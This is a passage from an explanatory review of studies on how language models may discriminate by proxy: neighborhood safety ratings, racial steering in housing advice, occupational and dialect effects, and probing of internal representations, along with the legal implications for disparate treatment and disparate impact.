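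| Model | Los Angeles: β for Hispanic share | Los Angeles: average gap in matched pairs | Chicago: β for Black share (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | −0.76 | +0.03 (−0.12 to +0.23) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.19 | −0.31 | 0.00 (−0.17 to +0.23) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.62 | −1.24 | +0.27 (−0.06 to +0.69) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.44 | −1.19 | +0.14 (−0.10 to +0.43) |
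| GPT-4o | −0.49 | −1.87 | −0.33 (−0.54 to −0.07) |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.52 | −2.30 | +0.13 (−0.20 to +0.50) |

The pairs match on crime but not on income, so some of the gap in the third column may be a penalty for poorer areas. The regression controls for income but assumes a straight-line relationship, which the pairs do not require. The two methods give the same direction in every model, so neither weakness alone is likely to have produced the result.

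Nguyen and Lin attribute the 1.14-point gap purely to who lives in the neighborhood. That goes further than the evidence, because the regression controls only for crime and income. Street lighting, empty sidewalks or a run of break-ins could also make a place feel unsafe at night. They did rule out one other explanation, that the models simply rate neighborhoods with obscure names as less safe. When they added each neighborhood's Wikipedia page views and how often its name appears in a large public collection of training text, β moved no closer to zero in any model.

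### Chicago

Chicago is so segregated that a neighborhood's share of Black residents and its violent crime rate have a correlation of 0.75. A model that responded only to crime would therefore rate the city's neighborhoods much like one that responded only to race. Comparing neighborhoods with similar crime rates but different shares of Black residents doesn't help much, because few neighborhoods have both high crime and a small Black population. Nguyen and Lin found only eight acceptable pairs, and the average gap in ratings within those pairs was not clearly different from zero in any model.

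They conclude that Chicago can't settle the question, and that its results are not evidence against the finding from Los Angeles. The first conclusion is right, but the second seems slightly too generous. Overlap between race and crime makes an estimate less certain, which should widen its interval. The Chicago intervals are wide, but for four of the models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4) they don't overlap with the Los Angeles intervals. If the regression is sound, these models penalize a large Black population in Chicago less, if at all, than a large Hispanic population in Los Angeles.

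The regression may well be unsound in Chicago. So few mostly white neighborhoods there have high crime rates that the result depends heavily on the assumption of a linear relationship. The Chicago data therefore neither confirm nor refute the Los Angeles result, so the strongest evidence for a penalty beyond crime and income comes from one city and one ethnic group.

### Does recorded crime measure danger or policing?

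Crime records such as arrest counts depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model could seem accurate when it has only learned where they patrol.

Nguyen and Lin answer this objection by separating homicides, which the police nearly always learn of, from offenses such as trespassing that officers mostly discover themselves. A model that had learned where the police go should rate a neighborhood lower when it has more of these discretionary offenses, even if its homicide rate stays the same. In Los Angeles, where the two rates have a correlation of only 0.18, all seven models instead gave lower ratings where homicides were more common and slightly higher ratings where discretionary offenses were more common. The result in Chicago was similar but less clear, because the two rates rise and fall together there. The Los Angeles test is limited because the police data omit drug and vice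 offenses, so the discretionary category is small and consists mostly of trespassing.

This is good evidence that the models' caution is more closely related to violence than to policing. It doesn't show that the penalty for Hispanic neighborhoods would remain with a better measure of danger. If the police record a larger share of the offenses in those neighborhoods, the records exaggerate the danger there, and the true penalty is larger than the regression estimate. The true penalty could also be smaller, because the records understate the danger if residents report fewer robberies and assaults. A more direct test would be to rerun the Los Angeles regression with homicides in place of all violent crime, though homicides are rare enough that a single neighborhood's rate would be noisy.

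### What the models know about a name

Nguyen and Lin also tested whether the models could tell real neighborhoods from invented ones, such as "Ferncroft Heights". Scores ranged from about 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B to 4.8 for GPT-4o, where 0 means a model can't tell them apart. The better a model did on this test, the more its ratings fell with a neighborhood's Black or Hispanic share once it was given the name. The correlation was −0.75 in Los Angeles and −0.71 in Chicago, but with only seven models, neither is statistically significant. A second measure, whether a model could identify which part of the city a neighborhood was in, gave correlations of −0.94 in Los Angeles but only −0.47 in Chicago.

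The researchers warn that the problem may therefore grow as models learn more about the world. That could be true, but the comparison doesn't adjust for crime. A model that knows Los Angeles well also knows more about its crime, and if crime in a city is related to the Hispanic share of its neighborhoods, that knowledge would lower the model's ratings of Hispanic areas. When the penalties are adjusted for crime and income, their rank correlation with recognition scores across the seven models is weaker, at about 0.64. Still, the evidence gives no reason to expect more knowledge to remove the penalty.

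In another experiment, the researchers paired neighborhoods with the wrong city, asking GPT-4o-mini about, for example, "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", which is actually in Chicago. The new ratings correlated at 0.89 with the original ones, so the model was responding to the name and mostly ignoring the city. Nguyen and Lin take this to rule out that the ratings merely reflect real differences between neighborhoods, but a model that recognized Englewood might disregard the mistake and answer about the real place.

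The most practical experiment was to tell GPT-4o-mini how a neighborhood's crime rate compared with the rest of the city. In Chicago, the correlation between the effect of the name and the neighborhood's Black share then weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and Hispanic neighborhoods still got significantly lower ratings than their stated crime rates explained. Wu and Xiao had more success when they told a model exactly how much weight to give each field, but a question about safety has no such formula. A company that adds crime statistics to its prompts should therefore test whether they help.

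Removing the name eliminates the penalty, but in most of these models it also eliminates nearly all their information about danger.

The study has other limits. Every question was in English, and the models gave a number without reasoning first. The researchers needed access to each model's answer probabilities, which restricted the choice of models. Six of the seven models date from 2024, but their age may not explain the results, since the newest model, DeepSeek V4, had the largest gap in the matched pairs.

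### Which neighborhood has more beautiful people?

Kerche, Zook and Graham ran a much larger audit in *The silicon gaze* (2026), but they had no benchmark to compare the answers with. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Each question named two places and asked which had more of some quality, such as better pizza, smarter people or better "vibes". They instructed the model to pick one and reply only with its name.

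The places included countries, states, cities, and neighborhoods in London (51), New York (73) and Rio de Janeiro (38). The researchers asked the model about every pair in both orders, which meant 5,256 questions per quality for New York. If the model chose the same neighborhood both times, that neighborhood gained a point and the other lost one. If the answer changed with the order, neither score changed.

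When asked where people are more beautiful, GPT-4o-mini favored neighborhoods with more white or affluent residents in all three cities. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked where people are uglier, more ignorant or smellier. They call this *trope bias*, the repetition of shallow stereotypes that are common in the training text but rarely offensive enough for a developer to filter out.

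They use *proxy bias* to mean that a model replaces a quality that is hard to measure with one that is easy to count. When asked which US states have happier people, GPT-4o-mini put states on the Pacific coast and in New England near the top, a ranking that resembles one by income and life expectancy. This differs from discrimination by proxy because no protected group has to be involved. The two can still overlap, because if a model treats income as a sign of happiness, and incomes differ by race, its ranking will differ by race too.

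Kerche and colleagues' design can't separate race from wealth. In all three cities, neighborhoods with more white residents also tend to be richer, and the researchers didn't calculate how closely the rankings matched either one. They describe their reading of the maps as interpretive. The design also can't show whether a neighborhood ranked high because of its residents, its prices or the number of fashion photographs taken there. The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* describes the neighborhood rankings as closely aligned with social and racial divides "rather than meaningful characteristics of communities", but Kerche and colleagues didn't test that contrast.

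Whether a model is responding to residents' race or to their incomes may matter less for ratings of beauty than for ratings of safety. There could be a good reason for a model to rate a high-crime area as less safe, but it is hard to think of one for rating the people of a whole neighborhood as ugly on either basis.

A ChatGPT spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), replied that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people use ChatGPT or how current models behave. The point about older models is fair, since the study made only one comparison with another model, on a single question, and that model, GPT-4o, was also an older one by the time the study came out. The point about forced choices is partly fair, since Khan and colleagues showed that preferences can vanish when a model may call two options equal. But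 when the study's researchers asked ChatGPT an open question, what the best country in the world is, it gave a long, heavily qualified answer that listed only rich and mostly Western countries.

### Judging the place and judging the person who asks

These two studies tested how models judge places without giving the models any information about the person asking. Housing advice also carries a risk of steering, where a model recommends different neighborhoods depending on who is asking.

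Suppose a chatbot recommends the neighborhood North over the neighborhood South to everyone who asks, because it associates South with the people who live there. It treats all its users alike, and the harm falls on South's residents, shop owners and home sellers. Now suppose members of groups A and B make the same request, and a chatbot recommends North to group A and South to group B. Even if it rates both neighborhoods equally highly, it has treated its users differently because of their group. The second case is much closer to the steering that the Fair Housing Act forbids.

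Steering and a penalty on places need separate tests, because a model can show one without the other. Researchers test for steering by changing only the user's race and checking whether the model's answer changes. They test for a penalty on places by comparing the model's judgments of neighborhoods that differ in who lives there.

*Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit for steering. It tested GPT-4 with 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in the ten largest US cities where racial and ethnic minorities together form a majority. The prompts varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered users by race and directed minority home seekers to neighborhoods with fewer opportunities, as measured by an index of social and economic conditions. When a prompt didn't give the user's race,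 GPT-4's recommendations most resembled those it gave to white users, a pattern the researchers call default whiteness.

### How stated preferences changed the advice

Samad and colleagues designed their audit around the fact that real home buyers usually say what they want. They followed the practice of fair housing organizations, which send pairs of testers with the same needs but different races to the same real estate agent. They tested seven models. Each prompt told the model to act as a local agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and suggest five zip codes to a home buyer. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race.

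The simplest prompt stated nothing else about the buyer. Four others each added one set of preferences: a family house with a yard, a fixed budget and a short commute, a quiet area with good schools, or a lively area with nightlife and public transport. Four more gave the same preferences and also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities and base its suggestions on them. The audit ran each of these nine prompts 20 times for every buyer and city, producing 2,880 sets of recommendations per model and 20,160 in total.

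For each model, the researchers calculated the correlation between how often it recommended a zip code to buyers of one race and the share of residents there of that race. A positive correlation means, for example, that the model tended to recommend areas with more Black residents to Black buyers. For each group, the table shows how many of the 28 combinations of model and city had a statistically significant correlation.

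| Buyer | Race only | With preferences | With preferences and inferred priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 6 toward own group | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward |
| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward own group | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward |

Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in each cell, so the counts are too high to dismiss. But most models in most cities showed no significant pattern for a given group, and a model that showed one in Los Angeles often showed none in Houston. The strongest correlation was 0.90, for Mistral Large and Black buyers in Los Angeles.

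The number of significant results rose from 18 to 25 when preferences were added, even though they gave the model something other than race to go on. Samad and colleagues conclude that the models interpreted the same wish differently depending on who expressed it. In their clearest example, buyers in Chicago asked for a quiet area with good schools, parks and a sense of safety. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 directed Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of them with few opportunities. The models directed white and Hispanic buyers, and buyers whose race the prompt left out, mostly to zip codes on the North Side.

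That comparison shows steering in the strict sense, because only the buyer's race changed. The counts in the table are weaker evidence, because the researchers calculated each correlation separately. A model that recommended white areas to everyone would get a "toward" for white buyers and probably an "away" for Hispanic buyers, even though it treated all buyers the same. Some models seem to have done something like this in Houston. When the prompt asked for inferred priorities, they sent Black, Hispanic and white buyers toward zip codes with more white residents. That looks more like a judgment about places than about buyers, and it would need a different remedy.

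A buyer or an agent could try to reduce steering by asking the model to infer priorities. This often weakened the steering of Black buyers, but not reliably. Claude's correlation for them fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago and from 0.42 to 0.36 in Los Angeles, but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. For white buyers, the prompt reduced steering in some cities and increased it in others. For Hispanic buyers, it removed the steering in Chicago, but in New York and Houston the models that showed a pattern steered them away from Hispanic areas.

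Asking for concrete things may be a more promising approach. The prompts with a fixed budget and a 30-minute commute produced little steering outside Houston. Words such as "safety" and "community" are more open to interpretation, and race can influence how a model interprets them. However, Samad and colleagues didn't set out to test specific requests as a remedy, and a buyer who wants good schools can't always express that as a number.

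The audit used models that developers have since replaced, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and ran them without internet access. Zip codes are also large enough to contain quite different neighborhoods. And the prompts stated the buyer's race, which few people do when they look for a home.

### Newer models and fixed lists

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, adapted the 2024 audit for a range of models, giving each a list of 20 neighborhoods per city to choose from. They measured how much better-off the neighborhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to Black users. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to show a larger difference, even though they scored as less racist on a questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Ranking the models by their questionnaire scores would therefore have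 put them in roughly the wrong order.

The newest evidence is more encouraging. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on requests from 150 imaginary renters in New York. Each request stated a budget, a number of bedrooms and a maximum commute, and came with 120 real listings. The model had to recommend five of them. Lo repeated every request with a white-sounding name, a Black-sounding name, no name, and a statement that the renter had a housing voucher.

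The models made many mistakes for all renters, often passing over apartments that were both cheaper and closer to work. Of 48 comparisons of the quality of the recommendations, 47 showed no significant difference. In the other, Claude's suggestions to voucher holders were about $28 a month cheaper, relative to the best available listings. Lo also made 105 comparisons of the recommended apartments' neighborhoods, covering income, rent, race and other characteristics, and found no significant differences. In the main test of the cheaper GPT-5.6 version, the typical recommendation was in an area where 4.7% of residents were Black, whether the renter's name sounded white or Black.

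Lo's results don't establish that newer models have stopped steering. Lo's models chose among preselected listings, whereas the models in the two earlier audits chose which parts of a city to suggest. Lo points out that steering could occur when the options are selected but not when a model chooses among them. The fixed list can't be the whole explanation, because Jung and colleagues also used one and found steering. But their list contained neighborhoods, not apartments with rents and commuting times, and their prompts stated the user's race. Lo's requests resembled the budget-and-commute prompts that had produced little steering in the older models.

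The listings also left little room to steer Black renters to poor neighborhoods. They came mostly from the expensive end of the market and included hardly any apartments in poor areas. The recommended apartments were in areas with a median household income of around $158,000, compared with about $82,000 for a typical area of the city.

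## What do tests of occupations, schools and other personal details show?

An occupation doesn't name a protected trait either, but men and women tend to do different jobs, and so do people of different races. A model that values some jobs above others can therefore favor one group. With many jobs instead of two neighborhoods, the formula for the group gap becomes a sum:

group gap = sum over all jobs of (share of A in the job − share of B in the job) × approval rate for that job

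A model could prefer engineers to secretaries, which would usually help men, and also prefer nurses to mechanics, which would usually help women. An auditor therefore has to add up the effects across the whole list of jobs instead of picking out one striking pair.

### Doctors, scientists and strangers

Life-and-death dilemmas provide the plainest examples of occupational preferences. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs*, gave GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide who dies. When one scientist was on one track and two people with no description were on the other, DeepSeek often saved the scientist, citing "the greater benefit to society". GPT models tended to discuss the arguments and avoid choosing, though in role play they sometimes saved a medical researcher. These were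 informal tests with a handful of wordings, so they show that a model can make this choice but not how often it does.

A preference for scientists would by itself have little effect on a whole group's approval rate, because few people are scientists. If 3% of group A and 1% of group B were scientists, even a model that approved every scientist and nobody else would create a gap of only two percentage points.

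Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas whose characters included doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people. They studied the models' reasons more than their choices. The 16 kinds of reason they identified included a person's future contribution, which would favor a doctor over a homeless person, and the need to save the underprivileged, which would favor the homeless person. Models relied more on duties, such as treating people equally, when they reasoned before choosing, and more on outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. A model's explanation for saving the doctor is therefore weak evidence of why it did so.

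Larger models may not be more egalitarian. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 75 model configurations with those people gave in the Moral Machine experiment, which collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human answers. The measure of closeness combines nine factors, including social status, so a model could get closer overall without getting closer on status. And if people favor executives over homeless people, a model that imitates them better will favor executives too.

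All of these tests force the model to choose, as *Utility Engineering* did, and none resembles a loan application. They are poor evidence of how a model would treat a scientist applying for a mortgage.

### Does prestige follow the people who do the job?

Ratings of ordinary jobs are closer to what lenders and employers would use. In *A Technological Construction of Society*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) asked GPT-4 to answer as an average UK resident and rate the prestige and social value of 580 occupations from 0 to 100. They ran each question 50 times and compared the averages with a survey of 2,429 people in the UK. The correlation was 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. GPT-4 gave higher ratings than the respondents, averaging 54 for prestige compared with their 46, and it overrated newer digital jobs such as data miner.

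GPT-4's ratings of job prestige were closest to those of white respondents aged 25 and over, while non-white men's ratings were among the furthest from GPT-4's. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a non-white man over 55 would, its ratings matched that group's only slightly better. A company that used these ratings would therefore be relying more on some people's views of what a good job is than on others'.

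Gmyrek and colleagues also review studies of people, which have found that occupations dominated by white men tend to have more prestige. GPT-4's ratings may not follow this pattern even though they track human ratings closely, because the part of its ratings that differs from people's could itself depend on who does the job. For example, if human ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with the share of white men in a job, the correlation for GPT-4's ratings could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.65. GPT-4's correlation would be certain to be positive only if the human one exceeded about 0.39.

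No published study seems to have made this comparison directly, so there is little evidence on whether models undervalue jobs because of who does them. Data on workers' sex and race are easy to get, since labor statistics cover hundreds of occupations, but controls would be harder to choose. Pay is an obvious control, but it may be low in care work partly because women do it. A study would also need a different prompt, because asking GPT-4 what an average resident thinks mostly tests how well it predicts public opinion, which might not affect how it scores a rental application.

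### The sex a model gives to a worker

Many more studies examine which sex or race a model gives to an imagined worker. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) covers 106 occupations, and *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) covers 41. These studies test whether a model's picture of the workforce matches reality or a stereotype. They don't measure how the model values the work, since a model could write about every nurse as a woman and still rate nurses above everyone else.

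Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured both things in the same model. They had OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), write 19,200 short life stories about workers in 15 jobs. Some of the stories came from the model before post-training, and the rest came from versions saved after each of the three post-training stages.

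In half of the stories, the prompt did not specify the worker's sex. In these stories, the odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training as before it, and 3.14 times as high after the last stage. For a job that started at 50% women, the increase by the last stage would bring the share to 76%. The stereotypes remained despite this shift, with secretaries still the most likely to be women and carpenters the least.

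The other half stated the worker's sex, with equal numbers of men and women in every job. For these stories, the most relevant measure is regard, a separate program's score of how favorably a text portrays a person. The table gives both measures for seven of the jobs, with artists as the baseline for both. Regard is in standard deviations.

| Job | Odds of a woman, if sex is left open (artist = 1) | Regard, if sex is stated (artist = 0) |
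| --- | --- | --- |
| Secretary | 8.21 | +0.13 |
| Nurse | 7.40 | +0.86 |
| Teacher | 2.29 | +1.20 |
| Professor | 0.63 | +0.98 |
| Engineer | 0.23 | +0.29 |
| Mechanic | 0.016 | −0.95 |
| Carpenter | 0.006 | −0.09 |

The two columns measure different things. The model nearly always wrote about secretaries as women but portrayed them about as favorably as artists. It wrote about professors more often as men and portrayed them very favorably.

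Gadhia and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether regard depends on how strongly the model associates a job with women, which the paper doesn't test. Across all 15 jobs, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.70, so the model tended to portray jobs more favorably if it associated them with women. Research on human prestige would suggest the opposite. But the check covers only 15 jobs and one small model, and stories about teachers and nurses may score well because they describe people helping others. Nobody has shown that regard in a story predicts how a model would score an applicant.

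### Degrees and colleges

A university degree also raised regard by 0.54 standard deviations, whatever the worker's job or sex. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for decisions about people. Eighteen models rated applicants for credit, jobs and rental housing from 0 to 100. The 32 applicant profiles varied in education, race, sex, age and citizenship, and each model rated every profile ten times in each setting.

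White men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings, and Black women with degrees had the highest. The gap between them was 2.9 points for credit, 3.7 for hiring and 3.6 for housing. Because the two groups differ in education, race and sex, the gap doesn't show how much a degree alone affects the average. The parts of the gap due to race and sex are also a different legal problem, because the models would be responding to protected traits rather than a neutral category.

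Suppose a degree alone adds two points, and 40% of group A but only 25% of group B have one. Group A's average rating would then be 0.3 points higher. This small difference could matter because the hiring ratings averaged 95 out of 100, and an employer who interviews only the top scorers could turn it into a large difference in interview rates.

There seems to be no comparable test of named colleges, so it is unknown whether a language model would mark down a graduate of Wellesley, as the hiring system in the earlier example did. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 in which models could give users worse college recommendations depending on the users' ethnicity. That is closer to steering than to judging a college's graduates.

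### What people talk about

Neplenbroek and colleagues studied a less obvious clue, the earlier part of a user's conversation with a chatbot. An earlier study had found that models suggested lower salaries to non-white users based on conversations that never mentioned race. Neplenbroek and colleagues wanted to know how large such differences were and where they came from.

They took about 34,500 real conversations whose authors had reported traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. To the end of each they added questions about what salary to ask for, whether to see a doctor, eligibility for benefits, the law and politics, with 50 questions on each subject. Three open models answered: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. (The number before the B is the size in billions of parameters.)

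The differences between groups were small. Where they were statistically significant, the average suggested salary differed by $342 between the two groups furthest apart, and never by more than $883. On the other subjects, at most about two answers in 50 differed. Suggested salaries differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, though.

The topics people had discussed best predicted these individual differences. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher suggested salaries, while those about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. This affects groups because people of different ages and backgrounds discuss different topics. Younger users more often discussed job hunting, which helps explain why the models suggested slightly lower salaries for them. Users in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, and the models more often told people who had talked about pets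 to see a doctor.

A conversation's topic can greatly change the salary suggested to an individual but have little effect on the gap between groups, as the formula for that gap shows. Suppose that a conversation about job hunting lowers the suggested salary by $1,000, and that 12% of younger users and 4% of older ones have such a conversation. The average gap between the age groups is then 8% of $1,000, or $80.

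Comparisons between pairs of users also show a larger difference by topic than by group. When two users belonged to the same group and discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary suggestions differed by $1,483 on average. The average difference was $1,508 when only the group differed and $1,677 when only the topic differed.

The evidence that topics influence answers is stronger than the evidence that they explain the gaps between groups. When the researchers added topic to their statistical model, the influence of the users' traits fell by only about 15%. This may be partly because topics were poor proxies in much of the data. In the larger of the two datasets, most participants got a ready-made opening question, so their topics revealed less about them than freely chosen ones would. People in the other dataset chose more freely, but their conversations were sorted into only 22 broad topics.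 People who use a chatbot for months probably reveal more about themselves than either dataset captured.

### Dialect and writing style

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, is the best-known study of how language models judge writers by their dialect. They gave models texts in African American English and in Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked about the writer. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

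Bui and colleagues (2025) later reported that language models also discriminate against speakers of German dialects, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to American English or to race. However, their study wasn't a replication of the original experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, and the models tested in that experiment are now old. It is still unclear how large the penalty for African American English is in current models.

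Smaller differences in style may also matter. Staufer tested thousands of variations of job-related prompts in *LLMs Infer Protected Attributes Beyond Proxy Features*. In the initial results, tone, spelling errors and local references changed what the models inferred about a person's qualifications, and therefore which jobs they recommended. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that the models inferred a protected trait, because a model could treat a spelling mistake as a sign of carelessness without linking it to any group.

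### Does the model infer the group?

The same doubt applies to dialect, topics and neighborhoods. A model might infer from the dialect that a writer is probably Black and lower its rating for that reason. Or it might lower the rating without inferring race, because its training texts associate that dialect with low-paid work. The rating would be the same in both cases, so a counterfactual swap that changed only the dialect wouldn't show which had happened.

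In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contained no demographic clues. They asked each model to infer the writer's sex, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most models that guessed defaulted to an educated, well-off white man from a city.

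These defaults have limited relevance to discrimination by proxy, because a model's guesses about users can lead it to treat groups differently only if the guesses differ between groups. A model that assumes everyone is white can't treat Black and white users differently because of that assumption, though the advice it gives everyone might suit white users better.

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested how accurately a model could guess seven traits of each user from 7,481 real conversations. They used Kimi K2.6, which is larger than the three models in their main experiment. It did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two traits, gender (an F1 score of 0.59 versus 0.50) and English proficiency (0.70 versus 0.59). For ethnicity it did slightly worse (0.68 versus 0.73). Models did far better with the Singapore resumes, probably because those contained recognizable markers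 that most real conversations lack.

Weak guesses about users make hidden inferences a less likely cause of the salary gaps. But information that a model leaves out of its answer may still influence it in other ways, so some researchers look inside the model.

### Probing and steering

Each layer of a language model turns every word or piece of a word in a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. Researchers use *probing* to find out what information representations contain. For example, they collect the representations of many texts whose writers' sex is known and train a simple classifier to predict sex from the numbers. If the classifier succeeds, the representations contain information about sex, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

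To test for use, researchers change the numbers and see whether the output changes. In *steering*, they find a direction in the numbers that corresponds to an idea, such as expertise, and push the representation along it:

new representation = old representation + strength × direction

A positive steering strength adds more of the idea, and a negative one removes some. If steering toward expertise makes a model hire more people, the direction can affect hiring, though it may not do so in ordinary use.

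Neplenbroek and colleagues probed Gemma and Llama and found only faint traces of users' traits. The probes did better than guessing in some of the later layers, but their best F1 scores were around 0.7 even on balanced choices between two groups, where chance would give about 0.5.

### Race, language and country of origin

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) looked at how Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B represent direct and indirect clues to race. They used clinical notes, some of which named the patient's race while others mentioned something related to it, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter.

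Probes trained on direct mentions picked out words such as "African" and "Asian". Probes trained on indirect clues mostly picked out countries and regions, such as Haiti for Black patients and Russia for white patients. Russia appeared because Russian was the language most often mentioned for white patients in the data. The two sets of internal units overlapped only partly. So a model given text about an interpreter may respond to a language or a place as much as to race.

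The researchers then asked the models to name the patient's race from indirect clues alone. Llama labeled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian, while the other two models made 36 and 21 mistakes in total. To find the source of the mistakes, the researchers reversed the effect of selected neurons (individual units within a layer). Reversing those associated with explicit racial terms corrected all the misclassified cases they tested in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Reversing those associated with languages and countries had less effect.

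This is good evidence that those neurons affect which race a model *names*. It is much weaker evidence that they affect a decision such as whom to treat first, which doesn't require the model to name a race. Hu and colleagues didn't test later decisions, and they caution that the relevant neurons may differ from task to task.

### Competence on the inside, equal hiring on the outside

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied how models represent a user's expertise, which bears more directly on hiring. They wrote some sentences in which the user sounded like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and others in which the user sounded like a beginner. They used the average difference between the model's representations of the two sets as a direction for expertise. A user's expertise score is how far the model's representation lies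 along that direction.

One study tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 questions about 20 professions, adding a line about who was asking. The score generally varied in sensible ways. It was higher when users said they worked in the relevant profession, and higher for adults than for children. But it also changed when only the user's race, sex or income changed. Gemma-2-2B scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, so the differences don't fit a simple pattern of hidden prejudice against minorities.

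The answers themselves differed less. Fuentes and Mueller measured how difficult each answer's language was, on the theory that a model writes more simply for someone it represents as a beginner. Difficulty varied with income but hardly with race or sex.

They also had the models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 resumes with names that suggested different races and sexes. The task came from earlier work by Karvonen and Marks. Steering along the expertise direction changed the share of candidates the models would hire:

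| Model | Steered toward expertise | No steering | Steered away from expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

Without steering, hiring rates didn't differ significantly between the groups, although the internal scores did. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of outputs can underestimate the associations a model contains. That seems right, but the table also suggests why those associations may not matter much here. Steering Gemma-2-9B toward expertise didn't change its hiring rate, so a slightly higher score for one group might not either. Llama hired 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap between groups. The candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so its decisions don't simply follow the score.

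The internal differences are better understood as a warning, because a new prompt, further training or a stricter cutoff could make them show up in the model's outputs. An employer who had tested only the earlier setup wouldn't know this had happened.

### From small open models to large ones

Probing and steering require access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers use open models, usually small ones that run on modest hardware. The three models that Fuentes and Mueller tested have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and are several generations old.

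Fuentes and Mueller's study shows that equal hiring rates don't guarantee equal internal representations, but studies like it can't show how common or how large the differences are in the models that companies now use to screen applicants. A larger model might infer a person's group more accurately from the same clues, or its developer might have trained it not to act on them. Panda and colleagues found that the tendency to guess didn't rise steadily with size, so we can't tell which from size alone.

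The most informative test for a neighborhood would be to remove a model's representation of race and see how much the address still matters, but no one has run it, even in small models. Suppose that changing an applicant's address from North to South lowers the approval rate by 30 points, but by only 12 after a researcher removes the direction that represents race. The other 18 points would seem to depend on that representation. However, Hu and colleagues' results show that a direction for race may also carry information about countries and languages, and perhaps about wealth, so removing it could reduce the drop even if the model had never inferred anyone's race.

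### Why the difference matters in law

If a model infers that an applicant is Black and rates the applicant lower for it, the case looks like disparate treatment. If the rating depends only on the applicant's neighborhood or dialect, the claim is more naturally one of disparate impact. Of the two, only disparate impact allows a defense of business necessity, so a lender with excellent evidence about repayment might defeat that claim but still be liable for disparate treatment.

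However, an internal inference wouldn't automatically make the case one of disparate treatment. American law usually requires a person's intention, and a manager who doesn't know about the inference doesn't intend it. On the causes view that Hellman describes, an inference that lowered the score would be enough, but on the reasons view it would count only if a model can act for reasons. A claim may be more likely to succeed under European law, because the court in *CHEZ* asked whether ethnic origin had determined the decision. A company that learned of the inference and kept using the model would be in a weaker position under any of these approaches.

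The two routes may not be separable in every case. If a mention of a Spanish interpreter activates representations of a language, several countries and an ethnic group together, there may be no clear answer to whether ethnicity or language affected the model's output. A court would then have to decide how much of the effect must come from the protected trait, since Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" does not specify an amount.

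A difference inside the model that never changes a decision probably supports neither kind of claim, because nobody has been treated worse. Probing is more useful once outcomes differ and the parties disagree about why. Rejected applicants could rarely probe the model themselves, since they would need its internal numbers.

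## What reduces the disparity, and at what cost?

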